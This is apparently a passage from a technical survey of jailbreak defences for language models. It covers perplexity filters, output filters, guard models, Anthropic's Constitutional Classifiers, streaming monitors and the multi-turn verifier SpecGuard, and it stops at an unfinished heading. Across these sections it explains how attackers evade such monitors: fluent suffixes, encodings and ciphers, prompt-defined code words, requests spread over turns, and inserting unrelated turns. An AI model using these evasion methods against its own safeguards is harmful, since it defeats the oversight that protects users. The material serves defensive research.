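In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed. The filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions across five models.

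They also tested a filter that checks ten tokens at a time, so that a short suffix can't be hidden in a long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of all 120 tokens is only about 70, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the prompt if it checked the whole text at once, but would reject the suffix if it checked each ten-token window separately. The windowed filter's false alarm rate was higher, at 8.9%, because one odd passage anywhere in a prompt is enough to trigger it.

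Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for a fluent suffix, by minimising

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

where L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter and passed the windowed one about 20% of the time, but by then the suffix was hardly more effective than no suffix at all. Shortening it from 20 tokens to ten helped the attacker. The success rate rose from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

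Jain and colleagues attribute the filter's resilience to the weak search methods available in 2023. Newer methods can produce fluent suffixes, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) note in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that these can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. Their detector instead looks for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token.

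Chao and colleagues' test showed that jailbreaks in ordinary English can get through without such a search. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that benign prompts can have higher perplexity than hand-written jailbreaks, in which case the filter tends to treat the benign prompts as more suspicious. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, report zero detections in 3,000 records of fluent attacks, but these records cover only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds.

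A perplexity filter is therefore most useful as a check for one kind of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked extremely well against unreadable injected text and poorly against readable text. The filter may need almost no extra computation, since a language model already calculates token probabilities. Jain and colleagues consider false alarms too frequent for the filter to block prompts outright, but suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to another defence.

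### Exact-match output filters

Another simple filter blocks any response that contains a forbidden string. This suits passwords and access keys, which developers sometimes put in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and revising its approach after each. The defences included extra security instructions, an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, and an output filter that blocked responses containing pieces of the system prompt.

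When used alone, every defence except the output filter allowed a severe leak in fewer than 300 rounds. The input filter failed first, at round 39. Deep and colleagues report that they found no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the output filter. However, they ran the output filter alone three times and all the defences together three times, with 5,000 attacks per run, for a total of 30,000. The smaller figure may count only one of the two configurations.

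However, the test could hardly have given a different result. The scoring program counted a leak when a response contained the secrets, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter also searched for literal pieces of the system prompt, so it blocked the responses that the program would have counted. A response with a reworded or encoded secret could pass the filter and still not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check that considers meaning. Literal scoring may therefore understate attackers' success here, whereas keyword scoring greatly overstated it in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

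The result does support the narrower claim that the filter can stop a literal copy of a known secret even when an attacker gets the model to write one, because the code that compares the strings does not follow instructions in the text. The false-alarm rate is unknown, as Deep and colleagues report no test on harmless conversations. A filter that blocks any phrase from the system prompt could easily block ordinary sentences.

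Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security tests for AI systems. The paper recommends keeping sensitive systems away from the public until tools like the company's own have verified their defences. It also recommends keeping secrets out of prompts wherever possible, which requires no product.

### Guard models

Exact matching can't stop instructions for a crime, because a model can word them in too many ways to list. A guard model is a language model trained to classify text by its meaning. One guard model, Llama Guard, is a version of Meta's Llama trained on examples from a list of risk categories. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software inserts the text into a template that describes the task. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, names the category. Llama Guard can check both prompts and responses,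 and a developer can change the categories by editing the template.

Yang and colleagues took 1,879 unsafe prompts and rewrote each with ten known jailbreak techniques. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.64% of the plain prompts and 57.48% of the rewritten ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 76.64% and 39.19%, respectively. The results varied widely by technique. Llama Guard caught 32.73% of prompts in Zulu, 4.84% in a simple letter-shifting cipher and 2.55% in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. Llama Guard's training examples were in English and did not include jailbreaks.

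To succeed, an attack prompt must get past the guard, and the protected model must still understand it and comply. But a large model can probably read some languages and encodings that a small guard can't, and an attacker could use these to disguise a prompt.

DecipherGuard adds a decoding step and a small set of extra weights to Llama Guard. Before classification, ordinary software decodes Base64, tries every shift of the cipher and translates Zulu into English. Yang and colleagues trained the extra weights on 940 rewritten prompts. With both changes, the guard caught 94.05% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 76.23% for decoding alone and 92.31% for training alone. A typical check took 371 milliseconds, including 38 for decoding.

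These gains may not extend to new disguises. Yang and colleagues trained and tested the guard on the same ten techniques, and the decoding step handles only the three encodings in the test. The disguised training examples were all labelled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned to recognise the disguise instead of the harm. The test could not reveal this problem because none of its 2,000 safe prompts were disguised. Brown and colleagues found a similar problem in judges that flagged harmless requests containing adversarial suffixes.

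Yang and colleagues combine detections and false alarms in one score, the square root of the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. Their scores imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.1% for Llama Guard to 1.1% for DecipherGuard, and was about 27% for a perplexity filter whose threshold was meant to keep it near 1%. That filter caught only 28.67% of the rewritten prompts, so it did little better than flagging prompts at random.

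Erase-and-Check can extend a classifier's accuracy on plain requests to requests with suffixes. It removes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a limit d, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any version. If the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. On average, the method therefore catches at least as many requests with suffixes as the classifier would catch without them.

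This guarantee increases the number of harmless prompts that are blocked. With d = 20, the classifier must check 21 versions of each prompt. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the versions are very similar, so the increase should be much smaller.

The guarantee also does not apply when the attack spans the whole prompt. Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check on fluent jailbreaks, and their average success rate was 13.16%, compared with 13.33% without a defence. Erasing up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt gave the same rate.

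Guard models also make mistakes when researchers use them to count successful attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging jailbreaks and found that the extra material in these attacks misled Llama Guard. Another judge caught 98.63% of the successful attacks, but only 29.09% of the cases it counted as successes were real. Ganon and colleagues scored their tests of RAIN with Llama Guard 3, and Pratap and colleagues also used it, with people checking some of the labels. A defence will look stronger than it is if the guard misses disguised harm in responses.

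### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on disguised examples from the start and concentrates on a few very dangerous subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert would need many reliable answers to complete a complex scientific process. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%.

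The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list helps prevent false alarms because the classifier also learns from harmless text on closely related subjects. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new training data.

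A language model without refusal training writes questions on every item in the lists, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another program prompts a model to invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages. Sharma and colleagues also add harmless conversations from contractors.

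They use this data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template and predicts a verdict as its next token. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code or to make the response unintelligible without the prompt. The output classifier reads only the response and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. The software stops the response if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because this check runs after every token, the product can display text as it arrives.

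For a response of T tokens, training the output classifier minimises

L = λ · L_NTP − Σ [ y · log p_k + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_k) ], summed over k = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include to stabilise training, and λ is its weight. The sum applies the final label to every prefix, even one that looks harmless. If 30% of the training responses with a certain kind of opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives that opening a probability of 0.3.

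Because the software can't resume a stopped response, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the response stops at the second token. Training on this running maximum reflects how stopping works but can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues start by training on each token's estimate separately and shift to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

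The paper's main results come from two different systems.

| | Red-teamed prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Human red-teaming | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
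| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

To test the prototype, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a lower bound of about 3,200. A response counted as an answer if its score against a list of expected details was at least half that of a typical response from a model without safeguards.

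None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, though nine answered more than six. When an answer had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, the best single report answered five questions. The most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

In many of the better reports, participants exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained long, rambling responses that happened to mention many of the expected details. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found that an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a response. Even a sound classifier gives little protection if the software doesn't stop a response as soon as it is flagged.

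A system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic would be useless as a product, and its strictness must have made the red-teamers' task harder. The improved version had far fewer false alarms, but the red-teamers never attacked it. Sharma and colleagues tested it on a large set of automated jailbreaks, including some that differed from those in the training data and some designed to defeat classifiers. These tests are good evidence of how well it resists known and related techniques, but not of how well it would resist a person who studied it for weeks.

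Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase of 0.38 percentage points was only about 19 extra refusals. At the same rate, a million conversations would produce 3,800. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, where a researcher or student is most likely to notice it. A version of the improved classifiers that covered all the prototype's subjects refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The classifiers for chemical weapons increased computation by 23.7%.

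Sharma and colleagues tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier with only written instructions or examples. Their trained classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer additional refusals and cost less. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise tended to improve the results. Mariaccia and colleagues had found that general models did better than specialised products, but they asked about many kinds of harm at once. A specialised classifier may need a narrow subject and plenty of suitable data to do better.

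On prompts from the red-teaming, the attack success rate was 14% without classifiers, 2% with only an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The rate without classifiers was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

### When the prompt explains the response

Two filters that each check one side of a conversation can both miss harm that depends on the two sides together. Suppose a prompt gives private meanings to some everyday words, and the response then uses those words. The output filter receives the same text as it would in an innocent conversation, so it must give the same verdict. The input filter receives only a list of definitions, which could belong to a game or a translation exercise. Stricter thresholds would catch more of these cases but would also block the innocent uses. Combining the two verdicts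 does not reveal how the texts are connected.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that red-teamers could exploit this gap. Some attacks disguised the response in a way that only the prompt explained. Others scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so that it became recognisable only when the model put it back together.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this general type. This gives some protection, since an attacker gets worse answers. However, the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that other disguises might reduce the model's capability less.

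Cunningham and colleagues address this problem with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then evaluates each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. The software stores the classifier's calculations for the earlier text, so each check processes only the new tokens. The existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so it needed no special training.

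In the tested version, the exchange classifier replaced both earlier classifiers. It used about 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model had to read the responses as well as the prompts. This increase applies only to the safeguards, so if they had previously added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, they would now add about 36%. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as with the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the compute by first running checks that needed less of it.

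## Monitoring a response or conversation as it unfolds

Anthropic's output and exchange classifiers are streaming monitors, which give verdicts on a response while the model is still writing it. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe such a monitor by the points at which it runs. At each of these points, after t tokens, it raises an alarm if

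P(unsafe | x, y₁, …, y_t) ≥ η

where η is a threshold chosen by the developer. Only the prompt and the prefix appear in the condition, because the rest of the response does not exist yet. After an alarm, the software can stop generation. A token-level monitor runs after every token, and a sentence-level monitor runs at the end of each sentence. An ordinary output filter is the limiting case that runs once, at t = T.

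### Why a prefix is harder to judge than a finished text

A harmless prefix can have a harmful or a harmless continuation. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that stops a response at the word "overdose" when the passage is about preventing overdoses.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, measures this uncertainty. The team took 500 prompts, each with the beginning of a response that annotators had labelled safe, and had a model continue each one eight times. A separate guard model judged about 12% of the continuations unsafe. The team's monitor had scored each beginning before the model continued it. In the group with the lowest scores, about 2% of the continuations became unsafe, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The score therefore helped predict whether a continuation would become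 unsafe, but even in the highest-scoring group most continuations were safe.

Frequent checks give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, as they do with Erase-and-Check. If each verdict had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless response, a monitor would flag 2% of harmless responses after 20 verdicts and 33% after 400. Verdicts on almost the same text are not independent, so the increase should be smaller, but a token-level monitor still needs scores that vary very little from one token to the next.

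Training data is another difficulty because most safety datasets have one label for each complete response. If a response contains three harmless paragraphs and then a dangerous one, the label "unsafe" covers all four. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier used such labels to learn to predict, from each prefix, how the complete response would probably be labelled. The FineHarm dataset labels individual tokens, but its creators had a language model label sentences, then marked the content words in the harmful ones. The Sing Team inspected these labels and found many errors. A word such as "heat" has no fixed safety label because its meaning depends on the surrounding text.

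### Verdicts on every token

In 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba released Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate classifier that judges each token as it arrives. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, the team labelled its training prefixes by sampling. A model continues each prefix several times, and the share of unsafe continuations estimates the prefix's risk, so six unsafe continuations out of eight give an estimate of 0.75. A language model then verifies the label. The labels show roughly where in a response the danger begins, but producing them takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per prefix, labelling every position in one 400-token response would take 3,200.

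Qwen3Guard-Stream can call a text safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, the software treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

FreoStream adds a second check to the 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the monitor flags a token, the same model, with a small set of extra weights, summarises how the response will probably continue. It then reasons about the prefix and the predicted continuation together and gives a second verdict. FreoStream blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

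To train the second check, Wang, Shen and colleagues cut responses off at random points and had GPT-4o summarise the missing part and reason about its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the actual missing text, and the researchers removed examples whose summaries matched poorly.

They tested the monitors on responses from GPT-4o, with GPT-5 as the judge. The attack success rates below are averages over four published jailbreak techniques, and the over-refusal rates are averages over four sets of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

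| Monitor | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed three-quarters of the over-refusals and let through very few additional attacks. It cannot catch an attack that the first monitor misses, because it runs only after that monitor raises an alarm. One of the four attack techniques, which hides words in a word game, still succeeded 27% of the time. None of the four was an adaptive attack on FreoStream.

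The improvement in the first monitor, from about 17% to 12%, has a less certain cause. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained it further using two gradients, where a gradient records how the training error responds to a small change in each weight. One gradient, g_s, comes from token-level safety labels. The other, g_r, comes from the examples of prediction and reasoning. They keep only the part of g_r that lies along g_s and add it to g_s. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

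g_s + c · g_s = (1 + c) · g_s, where c = (g_r · g_s) / ‖g_s‖²

They describe this as preserving the safety-related signals in the reasoning examples. But by this formula, the update always lies along g_s, so the reasoning examples can change only its size. The gain may therefore come mainly from extra training on safety labels, which the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream model supplied.

The second check also takes time, so Wang, Shen and colleagues run it in parallel with generation and cap it at 1,024 tokens. At 200 tokens per second, the longest check would take about five seconds. In that time, a protected model generating 50 tokens per second would add about 250 tokens to its response. A product must either hold this text back or let the user read it before the check finishes.

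### Verdicts on every sentence

SentGuard checks a response at the end of each sentence, when the text usually expresses a complete thought. A buffer collects the new tokens, and the user sees a sentence only after it has passed the check. SentGuard checks each sentence together with the prompt and all the preceding text, while the protected model writes the next sentence.

Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a training set of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut responses at sentence boundaries and labelled each prefix as safe, uncertain or unsafe. For harmful responses, they took most prefixes from around the first sentence with evidence of harm, so that the monitor would learn where a response becomes unsafe. They trained a model with 4 billion weights, first on complete responses, then on complete responses and prefixes together.

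On WildGuardTest, a public set of prompts and responses, the model caught 61.3% of harmful responses within two sentences when trained only on complete responses, and 88.7% when also trained on the prefixes. Yu and colleagues also compared SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 8 billion weights. A false alarm here means the monitor flagged a safe response at any point.

| Test set | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: Qwen3Guard-Stream | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen3Guard-Stream |
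|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Yu and colleagues argue that token-level monitors raise frequent false alarms because they judge fragments of meaning. These results support the claim only weakly. Across the four sets, the false-alarm rate averaged 8.1% for SentGuard and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had the lower rate on two of them. SentGuard was clearly faster, but the two monitors were also trained on different data, so the length of the text between checks may not be the reason. SentGuard's lead was much wider on Yu and colleagues' own StreamSafe test set, where it caught 89.8% of cases within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 36.9%.

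The two designs also affect the user's experience. The table is for a 400-token response made up of 20-token sentences, generated at 50 tokens per second, and a token-level monitor without a buffer.

| | Token-level | Sentence-level, with a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | 400 | 20 |
| Wait for the first text | One token and one verdict | One sentence (0.4 seconds) and one verdict |
| Text the user has read when an alarm sounds | Everything before the flagged token | Everything before the flagged sentence |

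If the burglar starts to explain a method halfway through a sentence, the token-level monitor may stop the response after a few words, but the user will already have read them. With the buffer, the user sees none of that sentence. Neither design can take back earlier text that the monitor wrongly allowed. More verdicts don't necessarily mean more computation, because a token-level monitor that stores its earlier calculations processes each token only once.

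Yu and colleagues estimated SentGuard's delay by replaying recorded responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences. One check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the delay would be 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When checking ran in parallel with writing, only the last check added delay at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished sentences faster than SentGuard could check them, and the delay grew to about 103 milliseconds. Checks might be slower on a busy service, which the simulation did not include.

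A monitor can also run at fixed intervals regardless of sentence boundaries, as Phan and colleagues' self-checks do. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of less than 6% for checks every 20 tokens. Its detector learns only from safe text and flags text that differs too much from it.

### Reacting to the question or to the answer

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard raised its alarm after an average of 4.7% of a harmful response. It may detect harm quickly, or it may be reacting to the prompt. The score for catching harm within two sentences does not distinguish between these explanations, because it does not record when the harm began. The Sing Team notes that most harmful responses in existing test sets turn harmful near the start. A monitor could do well on such a set by relying mainly on the prompt and making little use of the response.

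In August 2026 the team published SingStreamBench, a benchmark that separates the two. It has six tiers.

| Tier | Prompt | Response | What the tier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | False alarms caused by the prompt |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, then a safe continuation | False alarms caused by an opening that could have led to harm |
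| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harm | Whether harmless text delays detection |
| 4 | Original with added background | Harmful | Whether a complicated prompt confuses the monitor |
| 5 | One harmful question among safe ones | Safe answers, then harm | Both complications together |

A monitor that reacts only to harmful prompts should fail tier 1 by flagging the refusals. It should also raise the alarm too early in tier 5, while the answers are still safe.

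The team took prompts and responses from existing safety datasets and kept those whose labels three language models all confirmed. Language models then wrote the refusals, disclaimers and other additions. To find where the harm begins, the model Kimi-K2.6 labelled longer and longer prefixes of each response, adding one sentence at a time, until it reached the first unsafe one. People checked the 210 samples in the main benchmark, and a larger version has 2,428.

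The main measure is the token-level AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe token scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three safe tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unsafe tokens score 0.5 and 0.9. The unsafe token scores higher in five of the six safe-unsafe pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

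The table shows the results on SingStreamBench, its larger version and FineHarm. SingProbe, the Sing Team's own monitor, is a probe, meaning it reads the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. The team also trained probes on the same data using two other methods. One gives every token in a response equal weight. The other, the team's reproduction of the method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives more weight to tokens that already look harmful.

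| Monitor | SingStreamBench | Larger version | FineHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B, strict) | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 | 0.899 |
| Probe with equal weights | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Reproduction of Anthropic's method | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.948 |

These probes shared their training data and design, so the difference between equal and unequal weights shows how much the treatment of whole-response labels matters. SingProbe and the reproduction of Anthropic's method are practically tied. The reproduction covers only the training method, so its result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's actual system performs.

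The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream needs more caution, because the Sing Team built both the benchmark and SingProbe. On FineHarm, the one test set that the team did not build, all the monitors in the table scored within 0.01 of each other. Kimi-K2.6 labelled the benchmark's prefixes and also helped to label the probes' training data, so the probes may have learned its standard of harm, an opportunity Qwen3Guard-Stream did not have. The benchmark also counts it as an error when a monitor gives a safe prefix a high score because harm is likely to follow, although that may be a good prediction.

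A monitor that classifies whole responses accurately may still be poor at flagging unsafe content at the right time. Kelp, another kind of probe, separated safe from unsafe responses best when the team used the highest score in each response, with an average AUC of 0.991, but its token-level average was 0.919.

AUC also does not show how many false alarms there would be at the threshold a product would use. In a separate test on mathematics, programming and general questions, the strict 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged an average of 0.06% of responses, and SingProbe flagged 0.01%. Yu and colleagues had measured false-alarm rates of 4% to 15% for Qwen3Guard-Stream on safe responses from safety test sets. Most users would rarely see a false alarm, but someone who often asks about medicines or crime could see many.

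### When no single message is harmful

An attacker can spread a request over several messages, for example by mentioning a goal in the first, asking for background in the next, and later writing only "continue" or "be more specific". A monitor that reads each exchange separately may find nothing to flag. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) treats such a conversation as a sequence of events and checks it against written rules. This approach, called runtime verification, comes from safety engineering for systems such as robots and self-driving cars.

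SpecGuard first turns each exchange into a set of facts from a fixed list of 15. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful goal, asks for practical steps or asks the model to continue. Seven describe the reply, for example whether it contains procedural detail or effectively refuses, and two summarise the earlier conversation. The list doesn't include "this is a jailbreak", because Li, Chen and colleagues want the rules alone to determine the verdict.

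Ordinary software extracts the facts with 52 matchers, which search English and Chinese text for words, phrases and structures such as numbered steps. Further checks combine these findings. For a message such as "continue", the software looks for an earlier goal in the same category of harm. It also keeps the words that support each fact, so a person can later see why an alarm sounded.

Ten rules then describe forbidden combinations of facts. Four concern a single exchange, and six concern two exchanges in a row. Li, Chen and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, using the operators F ("at some turn") and X ("at the next turn"). One rule is

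F(harmful goal ∧ X(request to continue ∧ detailed help))

where ∧ means "and". It describes a conversation in which the user states a harmful goal and, in the next turn, asks the model to continue and receives detailed help. "Detailed help" stands for a substantive reply with at least one kind of specific detail and no effective refusal. Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a harmful request cannot trigger an alarm by itself.

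The software compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states. The automaton for this rule has three states, called "searching", "waiting" and "violation" here. The following conversation is invented.

| Turn | User | Model | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States a harmful goal | Refuses | Waiting |
| 2 | Asks an unrelated question | Answers it | Searching |
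| 3 | Returns to the harmful goal | Refuses | Waiting |
| 4 | Asks the model to continue | Gives detailed steps | Violation |

After the second turn, the automaton goes back to searching because the request to continue did not come immediately. An attacker could exploit this by always inserting an unrelated question. Another rule covers a return to an earlier goal, but it works only if the software detects that the new message refers to that goal. Once an automaton reaches "violation", it stays there, since later messages cannot undo what has happened.

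In live use, the model writes its complete reply into a private buffer. SpecGuard then extracts the facts and advances a temporary copy of each automaton. If none reaches "violation", the software saves the new states and releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the reply and leaves the saved record unchanged. The checks take an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor running four tasks at once, but the user has to wait for the model to finish the whole reply. Because SpecGuard checks only complete replies, it monitors a conversation as it unfolds but not an individual response.

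### What the theorem guarantees

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that, for any finite sequence of fact sets, an automaton reaches "violation" exactly when the sequence satisfies the automaton's rule. They also prove that a live check and a later audit give the same verdict on the same conversation, and that later messages cannot change the facts recorded for earlier turns.

The theorem starts from the extracted facts, so it does not guarantee that they are right. If the matchers miss a dangerous instruction because its wording is unfamiliar, the automaton correctly processes an incomplete record and raises no alarm. All ten rules require the absence of an effective refusal, so if the software mistakes a disclaimer for a refusal, none of them can detect harmful help in that reply. The theorem also does not show that the ten rules cover every way of spreading a request over a conversation.

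The test results therefore have to show how well the extraction works. Li, Chen and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models on 10,075 conversations from existing datasets. The table includes the two strongest of those guard models.

| Test set | SpecGuard: detected | SpecGuard: false alarms | GuardReasoner-8B: detected | WildGuard-7B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 29.2% |
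| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 53.9% |

On the English SafeDialBench, all four guard models had false alarm rates under 2%, lower than SpecGuard's. On the Chinese version, GuardReasoner-8B's rate was slightly higher than SpecGuard's, at 3.0%, and the other three had lower rates. The guard models were at a disadvantage because they judged each turn without the earlier conversation, so the comparison does not show whether written rules are better than a language model that reads the whole conversation. The paper also quotes published results for SafeDream, a trained detector that does follow the whole conversation. Its detection rate on SafeDialBench was 91.8%, with 6.6% false alarms. SpecGuard averaged 97.6% and 6.7%, but under a different test procedure.

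SafeMTData labels every complete attack conversation as positive, even if the model refuses at the end, so SpecGuard's detection rate on this dataset is not the share of harmful replies it caught.

The six rules about consecutive turns contributed less than one might expect. Li, Chen and colleagues ran SpecGuard with only the four single-exchange rules and then added the other six. Across all three datasets, the additional rules detected 381 more of the 5,666 positive conversations and caused 20 more false alarms. This is a good trade-off, but most of the detected conversations already contained an exchange that broke a rule on its own. Conversations in which every exchange looks innocent may be rarer in these datasets than the motivation for SpecGuard suggests.

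Li, Chen and colleagues describe an adaptive attacker who chooses each message in response to the last reply. However, their datasets were fixed in advance, so nobody in the test was trying to evade SpecGuard. They acknowledge that publishing SpecGuard's rules could help an attacker, but expect defenders to benefit more because defenders can inspect and revise the rules.

### What to do after an alarm

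The simplest response to an alarm is to stop generation. This saves computation, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it avoided generating an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful response, depending on the test set. But the user keeps any text already displayed, and a false alarm leaves an innocent user with an incomplete answer.

Withholding prevents this exposure if the monitor detects the harm before the software releases the text. SentGuard withholds one sentence at a time and SpecGuard a whole reply, so choosing between them depends on how long a user will wait and how much context is needed to judge the text. An intermediate verdict allows a more gradual response. For example, when SentGuard returns an uncertain verdict, the developer can either intervene or keep monitoring.

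The software can also replace the text with a standard refusal or another attempt. The Sing Team tested a method that resembles RAIN's search. The model wrote 24 short continuations from each of 16 safe prefixes, and the software discarded those with the highest risk scores before the model continued the rest. When the software discarded half, the share of unsafe responses fell from about 76% to 53%. A perfect choice of which half to discard would also have left about 53%, because the model had produced too few safe alternatives. Discarding 90% lowered the share to about 22% but left much more text unused. The starting rate is puzzlingly high, since the team had chosen prefixes for which only three to five of the first eight continuations were unsafe.

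Replacement can also spoil a good answer. In an experiment on medical errors, when an alarm went off, the Sing Team's software made the model less likely to choose words preferred by a copy trained on bad medical advice. This turned 12.6% of the erroneous answers into safe ones, but made 1.8% of the safe answers wrong or doubtful. Users may not realise that an answer has been slightly altered, although they would notice a refusal.

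Li, Chen and colleagues also mention sending a withheld reply to a human reviewer. SpecGuard suits this well because each alarm comes with the rule, the turns and the words that triggered it. But even at the lowest of its three false-alarm rates, 2.8%, a million harmless conversations would produce 28,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 2,300 hours, and each user would have to wait for the review before getting a reply.

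## Reading the model's internal states, and combining checks

A probe avoids most of the computation that a separate classifier, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, needs, because it uses numbers that the protected model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues later built a system in which a probe checks all traffic and a separate classifier checks only the exchanges that look suspicious.

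### A score for each token

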